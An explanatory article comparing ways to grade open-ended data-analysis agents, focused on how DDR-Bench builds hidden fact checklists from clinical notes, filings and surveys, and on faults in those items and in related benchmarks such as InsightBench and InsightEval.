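# Grading Open-Ended Data Analysis with Fact Checklists Instead of LLM Judges

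## Why free-form data analysis is hard to grade

A data-analysis agent is a language model that runs queries or code on data over many turns, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Researchers now give these agents databases without a question to answer and have them report their findings in prose. These reports are hard to grade because there is no single correct version. One approach is to ask a second language model how good the findings are. Another is to use a fact checklist. Researchers list facts that the data should reveal beforehand, keep the list from the agent, and then count how many of those facts the findings support.

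In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a database of de-identified hospital records and told it to start analysing one patient, without asking any question about him. The model listed the tables, looked him up, and found that he was 74 at the reference date and had died about three years later. Nearly fifty turns in, after finding that he had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely), it counted his other stroke risk factors across his 18 admissions. High blood pressure appeared in all 18, diabetes in 17, heart failure in 15 and vascular disease in 9. It wrote that this was a high-risk profile and that doctors would have reason to consider anticoagulants. About a dozen turns later it stopped and returned a long report that began with his age and sex and ended with a remark on how dangerous an acute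 stroke is for someone with several diseased organs.

Exact matching, where a program compares the output with a stored answer, cannot grade this report because nobody posed a question, so there is no stored answer. Even if there were one, such as "high stroke risk", an agent that made the same point in terms of anticoagulants would fail the comparison. So would an agent that investigated the man's diabetes instead and wrote only true things about it. A program could match the count of 15 admissions with heart failure, but a doctor cares about the inference from the counts to the risk, which is not in the database.

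*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of 160 works on getting knowledge out of tables, connects the difficulty to how directed a request is. A request for the correlation between drug dosage and recovery time makes clear what would satisfy the person asking. If they ask instead what patterns exist in hospital readmissions, it may be impossible to say whether an answer meets their need. "Analyse this patient" is even less directed. Exact matching is still the most common method in the benchmarks that the survey covers, although it has problems even with questions that are far from fully open. In all but two of the benchmarks whose questions the survey examined, more than half of the questions can be read in more than one way, but the scoring mostly accepts only one.

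Liu and colleagues turned each fact on their checklists into an explicit question and gave the questions to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an open-weight model. Its score rose from about 46% to 71% on company filings but fell slightly, from 35% to 32%, on data from wearable sensors. So on the filings at least, a good part of the difficulty lay in deciding what to look for, and explicit questions remove that part of the task.

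### The main ways to grade it

Researchers grade data analysis with exact answers, automated tests, human ratings, comparison with a reference text, LLM judges and fact checklists, and they often combine these methods. For example, *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) evaluates one agent in three ways: exact answers for spreadsheet problems, a checklist for tasks on company filings, and ratings of qualities such as insightfulness, readability and analytical depth for written reports.

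Open-ended analysis can still have an exact answer if the researcher restricts the form of the output. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which some producers ship bad batches. No column marks the bad goods, so the agent has to infer them from their effects on downstream orders and sales. It must return a set of supplier–product pairs, which is compared with the true set using the Jaccard index, the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. If four pairs are faulty and the agent names three of them plus one that isn't faulty, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. The agent has to explore the data, and its score is objective. But the researchers had to plant the faults and tell the agent what form its findings would take, which nobody can do for a real patient's history.

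Automated tests suit output that can be run. The grading scripts of *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-engineering agents, execute each output against a live database and check the results row by row. Running the output matters, because two language-model judges that applied the same scoring criteria to the text alone scored the finished products above 90, while the scripts gave them 52. Such scripts can't grade a written finding, such as a paragraph about stroke risk, because it contains nothing to run.

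Human experts can grade free-form reports and handle surprises that no script anticipates. But they are slow and expensive, their grades are hard to reproduce, and, as Gomm and colleagues observe, studies tend to use them only on small samples. Liu and colleagues decided against annotating every output by hand because of the cost and because they thought it would introduce subjective bias. With 291 cases and 22 models, they had more than six thousand final reports, not counting the intermediate findings.

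If an expert has already written a good report on the same data, a program can measure how close a new report comes to it. Older measures count overlapping words, but they correlate poorly with human judgements of free-form answers and do not reliably distinguish a correct text from a fluent wrong one. Newer benchmarks break the reference into points. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) attaches five to ten short factual statements to each expert-edited reference report and bases part of a new report's score on how closely its sentences match them. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific data, uses a language model to split both the answer and the reference into atomic facts and then rate their overlap from 1 to 5, with no penalty for extra findings that do not conflict with the reference. This makes the reference nearly a checklist. In both benchmarks, however, the agent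 starts from a stated question or topic.

### What a judge is asked, and what a checker is asked

LLM judges and fact checklists both use a language model to grade outputs. A judge rates how good an output is without a list of facts to check it against, while a checker only determines whether the output supports one given fact.

*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Rakuten India that answers business questions from company data by passing each question through five specialised agents in sequence. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 260 of the system's answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: factual accuracy, relevance, completeness, actionability and language quality. This is a careful version of the method, because the rubric gives criteria for every dimension and the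 judge has to base its accuracy scores on the raw query results. Three human experts applied the same rubric to 100 of the answers. Their scores correlated closely with the judge's (0.89), though the judge gave slightly higher scores.

On the 205 core tests, the full system scored 4.52 overall. Removing the agent that assembles the report lowered the overall score by 0.66, which the team attributed mainly to less consistent formatting, while the share of answers free of invented facts fell only from 93.0% to 90.4%. Removing the agent that does the analysis lowered the overall score to 3.38, but language quality stayed at 4.80. I would not call this a malfunction, since the rubric includes language and business users want readable answers. But a score that can fall by two-thirds of a point largely because of formatting is not a reliable measure of how much an agent discovered. Completeness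 is also hard to score when nobody has asked a question, because it is unclear what a complete answer would include.

LLM judges also disagree with one another more when they have no fixed standard to grade against. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, the rank correlation between LLM judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a frozen list of criteria for each question replaced free scoring on abstract dimensions. This is evidence only of consistency, because two models can agree and both be wrong, and the judges have not yet been compared with human experts.

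The checker in Liu and colleagues' study has a smaller job. It receives the agent's findings and one fact, written as a question and its answer. For another patient in the same hospital database, the question is what the final pathology of her ovarian tissue showed, and the answer is adenocarcinoma, a cancer. The checker decides whether the findings support that answer, contradict it, or contain too little to tell, and identifies the passage it relies on. It does not assess depth, style or usefulness, so a clumsy report that identifies the cancer earns full credit for this fact, while a polished one that omits it earns none. Liu and colleagues insist on the distinction between checking and judging, and call their method "LLM-as-a-Checker". The distinction seems sound, though perhaps less absolute than the name suggests, because a language model still has to interpret prose, and people can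 disagree about what counts as support.

### DDR-Bench as the agent meets it

Both patients come from DDR-Bench (Deep Data Research), a benchmark introduced in *Hunt Instead of Wait* (ICML 2026) by Wei Liu, Peijie Yu, Michele Orini, Yali Du and Yulan He of King's College London, Tencent and the Alan Turing Institute. It has three databases. MIMIC-IV contains records of emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 10-K contains figures from the annual reports that listed US companies file with the regulator, and GLOBEM contains daily signals such as walking, sleep and phone use from people who also filled in mental health surveys. The agent always investigates one of 291 task entities, each a patient, company or person. The start prompt names the entity but contains no question, as in the paper's example, "Start analysing the user with userid=2048." The agent can query the databases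 with SQL and run Python.

In the first turn, Liu and colleagues give the agent the names of the tables and a short description of each. In later turns, it gets a record of everything it has done so far. Standing instructions tell it to call one tool per turn, say what it is thinking, keep exploring with increasingly complex queries, and begin its last message with "FINISH:" when it decides it can gather nothing more. After each turn, the same model, in a separate call, writes a per-turn insight of one to three sentences, or "NO INSIGHT" if the turn yielded nothing. The agent's last message is its final report. The researchers grade both the insights and the report against checklists they made from material the agent does not get, such as the doctors' notes.

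The prompts may be slightly more detailed than the example. In the one wearable-sensor run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent begins by offering to analyse "how user behavior patterns change over time", which suggests that its prompt included a theme as well as the name. A theme is still much less specific than a question with an answer.

### Recall, precision and coverage

Gomm and colleagues define an insight as knowledge derived from data and joined to what a person already understands. Under this definition, nothing is an insight until somebody has interpreted it, which makes insights hard to grade. For scoring, it is enough to define an insight as a statement in ordinary language about what the data show that goes beyond a value someone could look up. "Heart failure in 15 admissions" is a borderline case, and "high risk of stroke" clearly qualifies. An item is one fact on a checklist.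 Some items in DDR-Bench are insights in this sense, while others, such as a patient's sex, are lookups.

Three proportions are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a patient's records hold 40 valid insights, and the checklist contains 10 of them. An agent makes 20 claims, of which 18 are correct, and its findings support 4 of the checklist items.

- Recall is the share of items that the findings support: 4 out of 10, or 40%.
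- Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- Coverage is the share of all valid insights that the checklist lists: 10 out of 40, or 25%.

Coverage is a property of the list, so it is the same for every agent. Nobody can calculate it for a real patient, because nobody knows the full set of valid insights. Liu and colleagues report recall as accuracy. If an agent is scored on recall alone, a claim about something not on the list doesn't change its score, whether the claim is true or false. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no list written in advance can contain every valid insight a model might produce.

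Checklists raise two questions. How much of a judge's subjectivity does a checker remove, given that the checker is also a language model? And what happens to the stroke-risk finding, or any other true and useful observation, if whoever wrote the list did not think of it?

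## How the checklist is built

For DDR-Bench, Liu and colleagues use two kinds of hospital record. The agent queries tables of diagnosis codes, lab results and prescriptions, and the checklist comes from the notes that doctors wrote about the same admissions. If a note records metastatic stomach cancer and the agent reaches that conclusion from the tables alone, it has found something that a doctor thought worth writing down, and nobody had to invent or plant the fact. However, doctors also write down things that never reach the tables.

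### From notes and filings to 2,058 items

Each of the three databases pairs tables with other material about the same people or companies.

| Database | What the agent can query | Where the items come from | Entities | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | hospital and intensive-care tables | clinical notes | 100 patients | 774 |
| 10-K | tagged figures from financial statements | text of the same annual reports | 100 companies | 849 |
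| GLOBEM | daily phone and wearable signals | survey answers | 91 people | 435 |

For MIMIC-IV, Liu and colleagues sampled patients by number of notes to include both simple and very complicated cases. For 10-K, they kept back the text sections most closely related to the figures, such as the business description and market risk disclosures.

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts factual statements from this text, and each statement becomes a question with an answer. Some questions need only a single lookup, while the most complex require an agent to combine operations, diagnoses and medications from several departments to determine a patient's pathology, or to compare ten years of financial trends with recent capital flows to assess a company's market risk.

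More than fifty domain experts then screened the facts to confirm that each was "reasonably explorable and inferable" from the tables. Liu and colleagues formalize this as a requirement that the mapping from data to facts be surjective, meaning that for every checklist item there must be at least one part of the database from which an analyst could support it. The tables may also support any number of facts that are missing from the list, so a checklist can meet this requirement and still have very low coverage.

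After the screening, people and a language model verified each fact again. That left 2,058 items for 291 entities, or about seven per entity. Each item links to the relevant parts of the database.

This is a serious effort by the field's standards, but "reasonably inferable" is open to wide interpretation. An expert might approve a fact based on what hospitals usually store but reject it after trying to write the query. Liu and colleagues don't report how many candidate facts the experts rejected, how often two experts agreed, or whether anyone had to produce a working query before approving a fact.

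### Survey changes instead of text

GLOBEM has no notes or reports to extract facts from, so Liu and colleagues use surveys that participants filled in before and after the wearable tracking period. They compare a participant's two responses to the same survey and turn the difference into a question with three possible answers: better, worse, or about the same. For one participant, emotional support given and received both improved, depressive symptoms and anxiety worsened, and social adaptation stayed almost the same. The agent has to infer such changes from the daily signals.

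Liu and colleagues chose changes over absolute scores because absolute scores are subjective and vary a lot between people. Subtracting one score from the other removes a consistent bias, such as someone always rating their mood two points lower than other people would. But it doesn't remove random error, such as the effect of a bad night before the survey. If the two scores have independent random errors, each with variance σ², the difference between them has an error variance of 2σ², twice that of a single score. So some of the people whose items have the answer "worsened" were probably just having a bad day.

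The paper also gives no cut-off for the middle answer, so someone has to decide how small a change counts as "almost the same". The facts behind the items are noisy, even though a program can match each answer to one of three fixed options. It is also hard to know what an expert's approval means here, because phone use can at best make it more or less likely that someone received more emotional support, whereas a diagnosis code for stomach cancer more or less settles whether the patient has it.

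### Planting the patterns

Few benchmarks are comparable to DDR-Bench. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of evaluations of AI in data science, names only three studies that give prominence to open-ended exploration. One is a benchmark that avoids the problem of derivability by creating the data to fit the facts.

Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, made 100 datasets modelled on tables from ServiceNow, whose software businesses use to track IT faults, equipment and spending. Each has 500 synthetic rows. The researchers decide on a trend, then generate the relevant column with a formula. To make IT faults take longer and longer to fix, for example, they use

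time to resolution = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data).

With a slope of 0.1, the time to fix a fault grows by 0.1 days per day, so a fault reported on the first day takes one day to fix and one reported 100 days later takes eleven. The other columns contain values sampled from lists of plausible values, and language models write the free-text fields. An expert annotator then writes a reference analysis of each dataset, with a goal, a sequence of questions, code that answers each question with a plot, and the insight to draw from it. To check quality, twenty volunteers with basic data-science skills rated the datasets, giving an average of 4 out of 5.

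InsightBench contains 475 insights by Sahu and colleagues' own count, and a later benchmark built on their data uses the same number. A lower count of 428, which might leave out damaged entries, also circulates. The original count should stand unless someone explains the difference.

The big advantage of planting a trend is that it is certain to be in the data, but this guarantee doesn't cover all 475 insights. Besides describing what happened, the annotators wrote insights that explain causes, forecast the future and recommend actions. For example, using a formula to make repair times rise doesn't guarantee that hiring more technicians is the right response.

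Planting anomalies also makes the task less open. Liu and colleagues object that finding them resembles information retrieval more than real analysis. This seems a bit harsh, since the agent still has to work out what the anomaly is. But the goals contain strong hints. One is to analyse "the discrepancy and imbalance in the distribution of incidents assigned across categories", so the agent knows there is an imbalance and roughly where to find it.

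### Faults in InsightBench, and in its successor

In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed a random sample of 50 InsightBench entries and found many problems. Some goals were too vague to act on, some questions had labels outside the benchmark's four types, and some questions had an answer but no insight. One question was about differences between departments, but the table had no department column. One insight was that there was too little data on "Cost Reduction" goals, although the table includes that category. The finding that most hardware incidents involve printers appeared as two insights from the same dataset, in slightly different words.

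Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came across similar problems by accident in *DataSTORM*, while testing their own database-research agent on InsightBench. To learn why the agent missed things, they took 20 insights that its findings had matched only halfway and traced the cause of each. They blamed the benchmark in nine cases (45%). The faults included a mention of printers in a dataset that had none, and a label of "high retention" for cities such as Tokyo and London with no evidence for it. This suggests that when an agent fails an item, the item itself may well be at fault. But 45% can't be taken as the fault rate for all of InsightBench, because the sample is tiny and contains only insights that the agent had trouble with.

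Zhu and colleagues built InsightEval to fix these faults. They kept the 100 datasets and used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, with human review at every stage. The model rewrites each dataset's goal to be more specific, and people check that it is clear and feasible. The researchers keep the old questions that still fit and have the model add more until there are ten, covering six types of insight. The model then writes code for each question, turns the code's output into an answer, and turns the answer into an insight. Reviewers delete what is wrong or misleading, and the team removes duplicates and generates replacements until nothing new turns up. This process produced 1,000 insights. Human experts rated 92% to 95% of the material acceptable, depending on whether they were judging correctness, rationality or coherence.

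The examples Zhu and colleagues print are less reassuring, because two of them contradict each other and an agent can't get both right. In a dataset about who reports IT faults, the first insight is that David Loo has reported far more than anyone else, while the ninth is that every caller, including him, reported exactly 125.

In a dataset about managers, six of the ten insights are about the gap between Ed Gompf, who manages 76 people in the IT department, and Mariano Maury, who manages 25. One of the six came from a question about how complete the data are, which the gap doesn't answer. Another gives 76 as "304% more" than 25, when it is 204% more. These are two datasets out of a hundred, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and experts had reviewed both.

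The duplicates probably survived because Zhu and colleagues measured redundancy mainly by the overlap in vocabulary between insights, which averages 0.05 in InsightEval against 0.16 in InsightBench. Six sentences can state the same gap, one in terms of burnout, another in terms of inefficiency, and still have little vocabulary in common.

### Trying out DDR-Bench's own items

Liu and colleagues print three sample checklists with 25 items in total, about 1% of the benchmark. This sample is too small to estimate how common any fault is, but large enough to see what kinds of fault got past the screening.

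Ten of the items are about the woman whose ovarian tissue contained adenocarcinoma. An agent can look up her sex and, most likely, the departments that treated her. It probably can't establish another item, that she is allergic to shrimp and to ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug. Doctors ordinarily record allergies in their notes. In the tables, the allergies would most likely appear as diagnosis codes, since the classification US hospitals use for billing has codes for a seafood allergy and for allergies to miscellaneous drugs. With luck, an agent could learn from these codes that she is allergic to seafood and to some drug. It might also notice that she never received ondansetron despite having cancer, but there could be many reasons for that besides an allergy.

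The answer for the type of cancer is signet ring adenocarcinoma of the stomach, named for the shape of its cells. Diagnosis codes mostly record where a cancer is, not what its cells look like. But stomach cancer that has spread to an ovary is often of this type, so an agent with medical knowledge could make a good guess from the codes for the two sites. A doctor would still want a pathology report to confirm it. Whether the tables support the fact depends on how much outside knowledge an inference may use.

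Two of her items also seem to conflict. According to one, surgeons removed her left ovary and fallopian tube laparoscopically (through small incisions). According to the answer to another, they removed them after switching to open surgery. An agent that found a procedure code for open removal might be right about the patient and still fail the first item.

The question in the second sample is why earnings rose in 2024 at American Electric Power (AEP), a large US utility. The first part of the answer is a set of private letter rulings, which are the US tax authority's written replies to a single taxpayer about how the law applies to its situation. The rulings changed how AEP, when setting customers' rates, could treat past tax losses that it could carry forward. The tables hold tagged figures such as revenue and net income. An agent could see from these that profit rose, and perhaps that tax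 expense or deferred-tax balances moved oddly in the same year. "Some one-off tax or regulatory item seems to have lifted profit" would be an excellent inference. But the agent couldn't tell from the figures that the authority had issued a ruling, unless a tag happened to name it.

The answer for AEP includes an outside event, which is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper. When Liu and colleagues discuss facts that models remember from training, they write that tying a financial change to an outside event earns no extra credit, because they score only conclusions that can be derived from the data.

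Three of the ten items also concern the same profit rise. They cover what improved earnings in 2024, how and why profitability changed that year, and the trend in profit margins. All three have roughly the same answer, and a fourth item covers the effect of the same tax rulings on the balance sheet. An agent could therefore gain or lose four of the ten items depending on whether it works out the role of the tax rulings.

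Positive correlation between items' outcomes reduces the evidence a checklist provides. A group of m items whose outcomes have an average correlation of r carries about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent items. With an illustrative r of 0.8, the three profit items would count as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.2, independent items. The 849 items for 10-K may therefore amount to considerably fewer separate tests.

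### Asking the questions outright

Liu and colleagues put the checklist items to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B as explicit questions, which might have shown whether the items are fair. The first two columns give the model's results when it explored freely.

| Database | Per-turn insights | Final report | Explicit questions | Items still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 16.80% | 20.80% | 27.13% | 564 of 774 |
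| 10-K | 45.58% | 31.10% | 70.55% | 250 of 849 |
| GLOBEM | 35.40% | 32.87% | 31.95% | 296 of 435 |

Liu and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the tasks are solvable in principle, and attribute the remaining failures to the model. Their conclusion about solvability is fair for many of the 10-K items, but a question can give away part of its answer. Anyone who reads "What were the main drivers of the company's improved earnings in 2024?" already knows that earnings improved. Several of the hospital items are yes-or-no questions, and the answer to all four in the printed sample is yes.

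The model's 27% accuracy on MIMIC-IV doesn't show how many checklist items can be derived from the tables or how good the model is at solving those items. Ignoring lucky guesses, accuracy is d × s, where d is the share of items the tables can support and s is the share of those the model solves. It could be that 90% of the items are derivable and the model solves 30% of them, in which case the checklist is fine and the model is weak. It could equally be that 30% are derivable and the model solves 90% of them, in which case the model is good and most of the checklist is unfair.

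GLOBEM is worse because guessing affects the scores. Each question has three possible answers, so picking at random would score about 33%, slightly more than the 31.95% Qwen scored when given the question. Qwen's score could mean that the wearable data contained no usable information about the survey changes, or that the model couldn't extract it. Some stronger models reach about 40% when exploring freely, which suggests the data may contain a real signal, though how far that beats guessing depends on how common each answer is.

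Liu and colleagues also annotated by hand 206 items that models had failed, and attributed 58% of the errors to insufficient exploration. Their eight error categories all describe agent mistakes, such as stopping too early, misreading a trend or getting stuck debugging. None covers an item that the tables can't support. Liu, Jiang and colleagues allowed for that possibility and found it in nearly half of their much smaller sample. If an annotator can only choose between kinds of agent error, a search for an allergy that isn't in the tables will look like insufficient exploration.

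A doctor could estimate d directly by trying to answer the hospital items from the tables alone, without the notes. An easier option is to pool the existing results. If any of the 22 models has supported an item, the item is probably derivable, so an expert could start by reviewing the items that no model has supported.

### What a good item looks like

Researchers who study rubrics, the lists of criteria people use to grade written answers, have named several of these faults. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine ways a rubric can fail. For example, its criteria may bundle several requirements together, repeat one another, use subjective language, or rest on wrong assumptions about the task. To test whether such faults can be detected, they deliberately introduced them into 60 rubrics written by human experts,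 producing 720 faulty versions.

They then showed 480 of the damaged rubrics and the 60 originals to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and asked it to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 57% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier did better on the damaged ones, at 75%, by looking at how 17 measurements changed between the original and the damaged version. A new checklist has no undamaged original to compare it with, so that method doesn't transfer directly. The model's result is more relevant to DDR-Bench, where a language model helps to verify the items, and it suggests that the human experts have to do most of the verification.

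First, a good item is atomic, meaning it makes one claim that the findings either support or don't. The AEP answer on earnings lists four causes of the rise and two things that partly offset it. If that whole answer were one item, a checker that can only pass or fail it couldn't give partial credit to an agent that found two of the causes. Compound items are also easy to mistake for good ones. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the rubric's average relevance score rose by a large margin, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task.

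However, items can be split too finely. "High risk of stroke" is inferred from several diagnoses, and a separate item for each diagnosis would test lookups rather than the inference. Each item should therefore be one conclusion, even if it takes many values to reach. Items also shouldn't repeat each other, because repetition gives a fact extra weight. Explicit weights are easy to get wrong too. Aich and colleagues found that points tended to favour less essential criteria in 10 of the 48 expert rubrics where a comparison was possible. However, the experts who judged what was essential were simulated by a language model, which weakens this evidence.

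A good item can also be derived from the data the agent has. The most convincing proof of this is a reference query, or a short chain of them, with a sentence on how the results lead to the fact. For AEP, writing that proof would probably have turned "favourable tax rulings" into something like "an unusual tax or regulatory item raised profit in 2024", if the figures show one. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is a set of 223 professional tasks in which a model has to identify the real problem. Similarly, each task's materials contain every fact a practitioner would need to frame the situation, so no task requires guessing at a missing input.

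Each item should also be unambiguous. "What allergies are listed?" refers to a document the agent has never seen, and it doesn't specify whether finding one of the two allergies is enough. Several AEP items refer to "recent years" or a "material" change without saying which years or how large a change. The survey items need a stated cut-off for "almost the same". One way to test an item is to give it to two people with the same findings and see whether they reach the same verdict.

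Lastly, a good item is hard to guess without the tables. Some of the AEP items would be true of almost any regulated utility: regulators have a large say in its rates, and slow rate decisions hurt its earnings. An agent could write both after reading only the company's name. One could catch such items by having a model write a report from just the company's name and industry, then removing or rewriting every item that this report supports.

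Answers can also leak through the data itself. Maloo found task files that did this, including a contract summary that described certain terms as "Surprisingly loose", and rewrote them to present only the raw terms. He also reworded facts that stood out too much from the surrounding text, so that a model would have to understand the situation to see why they mattered. This kind of difficulty is useful, but an item that is hard to guess merely because it is obscure, like a shrimp allergy, reveals very little about whether the agent can analyse data.

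## How findings are checked after the run

Liu and colleagues check findings post hoc, using two separate programs. One runs the agent and saves everything it does, and the other later compares the saved findings with a checklist. The agent's prompts don't mention the checklist, so it can't aim its queries at the items. Because the run doesn't use the checklist, researchers can also grade an old run again if they correct the list.

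### From the tables to the checker

One checklist item for the woman with cancer in her ovary is "What diagnosis is listed as the primary oncologic diagnosis?" The answer is metastatic gastric adenocarcinoma, a stomach cancer that has spread. Liu and colleagues published her checklist but no run to go with it, so this example applies their procedure to invented findings.

Suppose that in its tenth turn the agent looks up the patient's diagnosis codes and finds one for stomach cancer and one for a secondary cancer of the ovary. The per-turn insight might then be "The patient has stomach cancer that has spread to the ovary." To write it, the model gets the task, the agent's message from that turn and the query result, but not the earlier turns. The insight doesn't go back into the agent's record. The agent moves on to her operations and medications, and decides when to stop and write its final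 report. However, Liu and colleagues cut off a few runs at 100 turns because the models were repeating the same debugging steps.

The checker, GPT-5 mini, receives the findings together with the question and the answer only after the run. Liu and colleagues check the per-turn insights and the final report separately, so an agent can pass an item on one and fail it on the other.

A per-turn insight can include only information from its turn. The finding about the 74-year-old man's stroke risk fit into one insight because the agent had counted all his risk factors in a single query. If it had counted them over five turns, no insight could have combined them unless the agent had repeated the earlier counts in a later message. The final report can include findings from the whole run, but the agent may leave some out.

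On company filings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's per-turn insights supported 77% of the items, while its final reports supported 61%, a gap of about 136 items. GLM-4.6 dropped from 60% to 36%. GPT-5.1 rose from 38% to 45%, so its reports must have contained conclusions that its per-turn insights lacked.

Claude's gap probably has causes besides forgetfulness. Dozens of insights give the checker more text in which to find support. The checker can also cite several insights for one item, so it may combine two observations that the agent never connected. The final report is the better test of what a reader would learn from the agent, while the per-turn insights are more useful for finding out whether the agent came across a fact at all. *EvoOntology* (2026), a later study of an add-on for data agents, also reports the two scores separately on the 10-K data.

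### Three verdicts on one item

The prompt gives the checker four steps. The checker first determines whether the findings provide evidence for the answer, then identifies the numbered messages that support or contradict the answer, extracts the relevant text, and returns one of three labels: CORRECT_INFO, INCORRECT_INFO or INSUFFICIENT_INFO. Here is how it might label three different findings about the woman's main cancer.

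| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She has stomach cancer that has spread to the ovary." | Correct | It gives the original site and the spread. |
| "Her cancer began in the ovary and later spread to the stomach." | Incorrect | It names a different primary cancer. |
| "She had abdominal surgery and two long stays in hospital." | Insufficient | It fits the answer but doesn't identify a cancer. |

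Even the first verdict takes some interpretation. The finding mentions cancer without specifying adenocarcinoma. A strict checker might require the exact type, but a lenient one would accept the finding because most stomach cancers are adenocarcinomas. In the samples that Liu and colleagues annotated by hand, people mostly agreed with the checker.

Checking is harder when an agent revises a conclusion during the run. Suppose it writes in turn 10 that the cancer began in the ovary, then finds an older stomach diagnosis and corrects itself in turn 31. The checker receives both insights, one contradicting the answer and the other supporting it, and the four steps include no rule for choosing between them. Correcting an early mistake is a normal part of analysis, so a sensible rule would be to count the agent's latest position. The final report mostly avoids this problem because the agent can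 leave the mistake out.

Liu and colleagues considered having a model answer the question from the findings and then compare its answer with the true one. They rejected this design because free-form answers are hard to standardize for comparison. Giving the checker the true answer avoids that step but also reveals what to look for. Someone who knows that the answer is stomach cancer may see support in a vague remark about "advanced gastrointestinal disease", even though a reader who didn't know the answer would have learned very little from it.

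The checker compares each claim with a listed fact and has no access to the database. Suppose the hospital's coders had recorded the ovary as the original site by mistake. An agent that reported the codes faithfully would be marked "incorrect", while one that guessed stomach cancer without looking at any relevant data would be marked "correct". Liu and colleagues link each insight to the query and result behind it, so a person could check which agent had evidence, but the checker doesn't use those links.

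### The survey questions

For GLOBEM, GPT-5 mini gets the agent's insights and a question, but not the answer. It picks one of the three options, and a program checks whether its choice exactly matches the survey answer.

This makes the marking objective, but it leaves part of the agent's analysis to GPT-5 mini. In the GLOBEM run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent found a sudden change on day 28. Phone unlocks rose from 34 to 102 a day, screen time rose by 134%, distance travelled by 211%, and a measure of closeness to other people by 52%. The agent wrote that this might indicate a change in psychological status, but did not say in that insight whether the change was for better or worse. More travel and more company might suggest that someone feels better, while more screen time might suggest the opposite. If the agent adds nothing more specific, GPT-5 mini has to infer the person's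 mood from the behaviour, and the agent is scored on that inference.

GPT-5 mini also has no "insufficient" option, so it has to choose an answer even if the insights contain nothing useful, and it will sometimes be right by luck. Adding a fourth option, "not stated in the insights", would fix this and show how often agents reach any conclusion about mood.

### Extracting a checklist from the output too

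*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that DDR-Bench leaves out. Its 11 tasks include summarising a legal case and writing a clinical note. Each example comes with a reference text by a human expert, and each task has a rubric of aspects the output should cover. The rubric for legal summaries lists 26, including the cause of action and the remedy the plaintiffs want.

Their procedure, CLEAR, turns the output and the expert's reference into checklists before comparing them. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, extracts what the output contains on each aspect, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing. For most tasks, GPT-4o has already done the same with the reference. GPT-4o then compares the two extracts for each aspect in both directions.

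Suppose the expert's reference says that the plaintiffs wanted an injunction and damages. An output that mentions only damages passes on precision, because everything in it is in the reference, but fails on recall, because it omits the injunction. An output that lists an injunction, damages and legal costs passes on recall but fails on precision, because legal costs are not in the reference. The final score is the harmonic mean F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the proportion of aspects that pass on precision and R is the proportion that pass on recall.

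DDR-Bench's checker would probably mark the output with the extra legal costs as correct, since the output supports the listed answer. CLEAR penalises the addition, but it doesn't measure precision across all claims, because its extraction ignores anything outside the rubric. GPT-4o also compares only the two extracts and doesn't check the court filings, so CLEAR, like DDR-Bench, can't detect an error in the reference.

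Separating extraction from comparison helps distinguish missing content from wrong content. The models that Ruan and colleagues tested could produce content for more than 67% of the required aspects, but the best had an F1 of only 26.8%, so much of the problem was wrong or incomplete content. DDR-Bench's distinction between "incorrect" and "insufficient" could provide similar information.

The extra step can introduce errors. Qwen's extracts matched GPT-4o's with an F1 of about 90% on four of the tasks, so some content gets lost or distorted before the comparison starts. CLEAR also needs every case in a task to share the same aspects. That is reasonable for legal summaries but suits open exploration less well, because what matters about one patient may be irrelevant for another.

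### What hiding the questions prevents

Contamination means that a model has seen test material in training. On an ordinary benchmark, a model that has memorised a question and its answer can repeat the answer when asked. DDR-Bench never asks the model its questions, so memorised pairs are much less useful. Liu and colleagues also reworded the column names and data descriptions, which makes a familiar database harder to recognise.

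However, the agent does know which company it is investigating. In the 10-K run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent's first message names Phillips 66, a US oil refiner. Its final report describes 2020 as a loss year during the pandemic and attributes the high revenue of 2022 partly to energy price spikes. Both remarks are sensible, but the agent would have needed outside knowledge to make them from tagged financial figures. A model may know a great deal about a large company's history and can recall it without being asked a question.

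The 10-K answers come from the text of annual reports, which are public. A model that read American Electric Power's report in training might remember the tax rulings that lifted its profit in 2024. If the model writes about those rulings, the checker cannot tell whether it worked them out or remembered them. The hospital and wearable data are safer because they use numbers in place of names, which leaves a model little to recall.

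The questions are also hidden from the agent only during the run. Liu and colleagues have published the full 10-K checklist, the database and the agents' runs. They say the benchmark contains no question-and-answer data, which is true of what the agent receives, but the checklist is a public file of questions and answers. A model trained on that file could write the answers into its findings given only the company's name. Access to the hospital and wearable data requires certification, which offers more protection.

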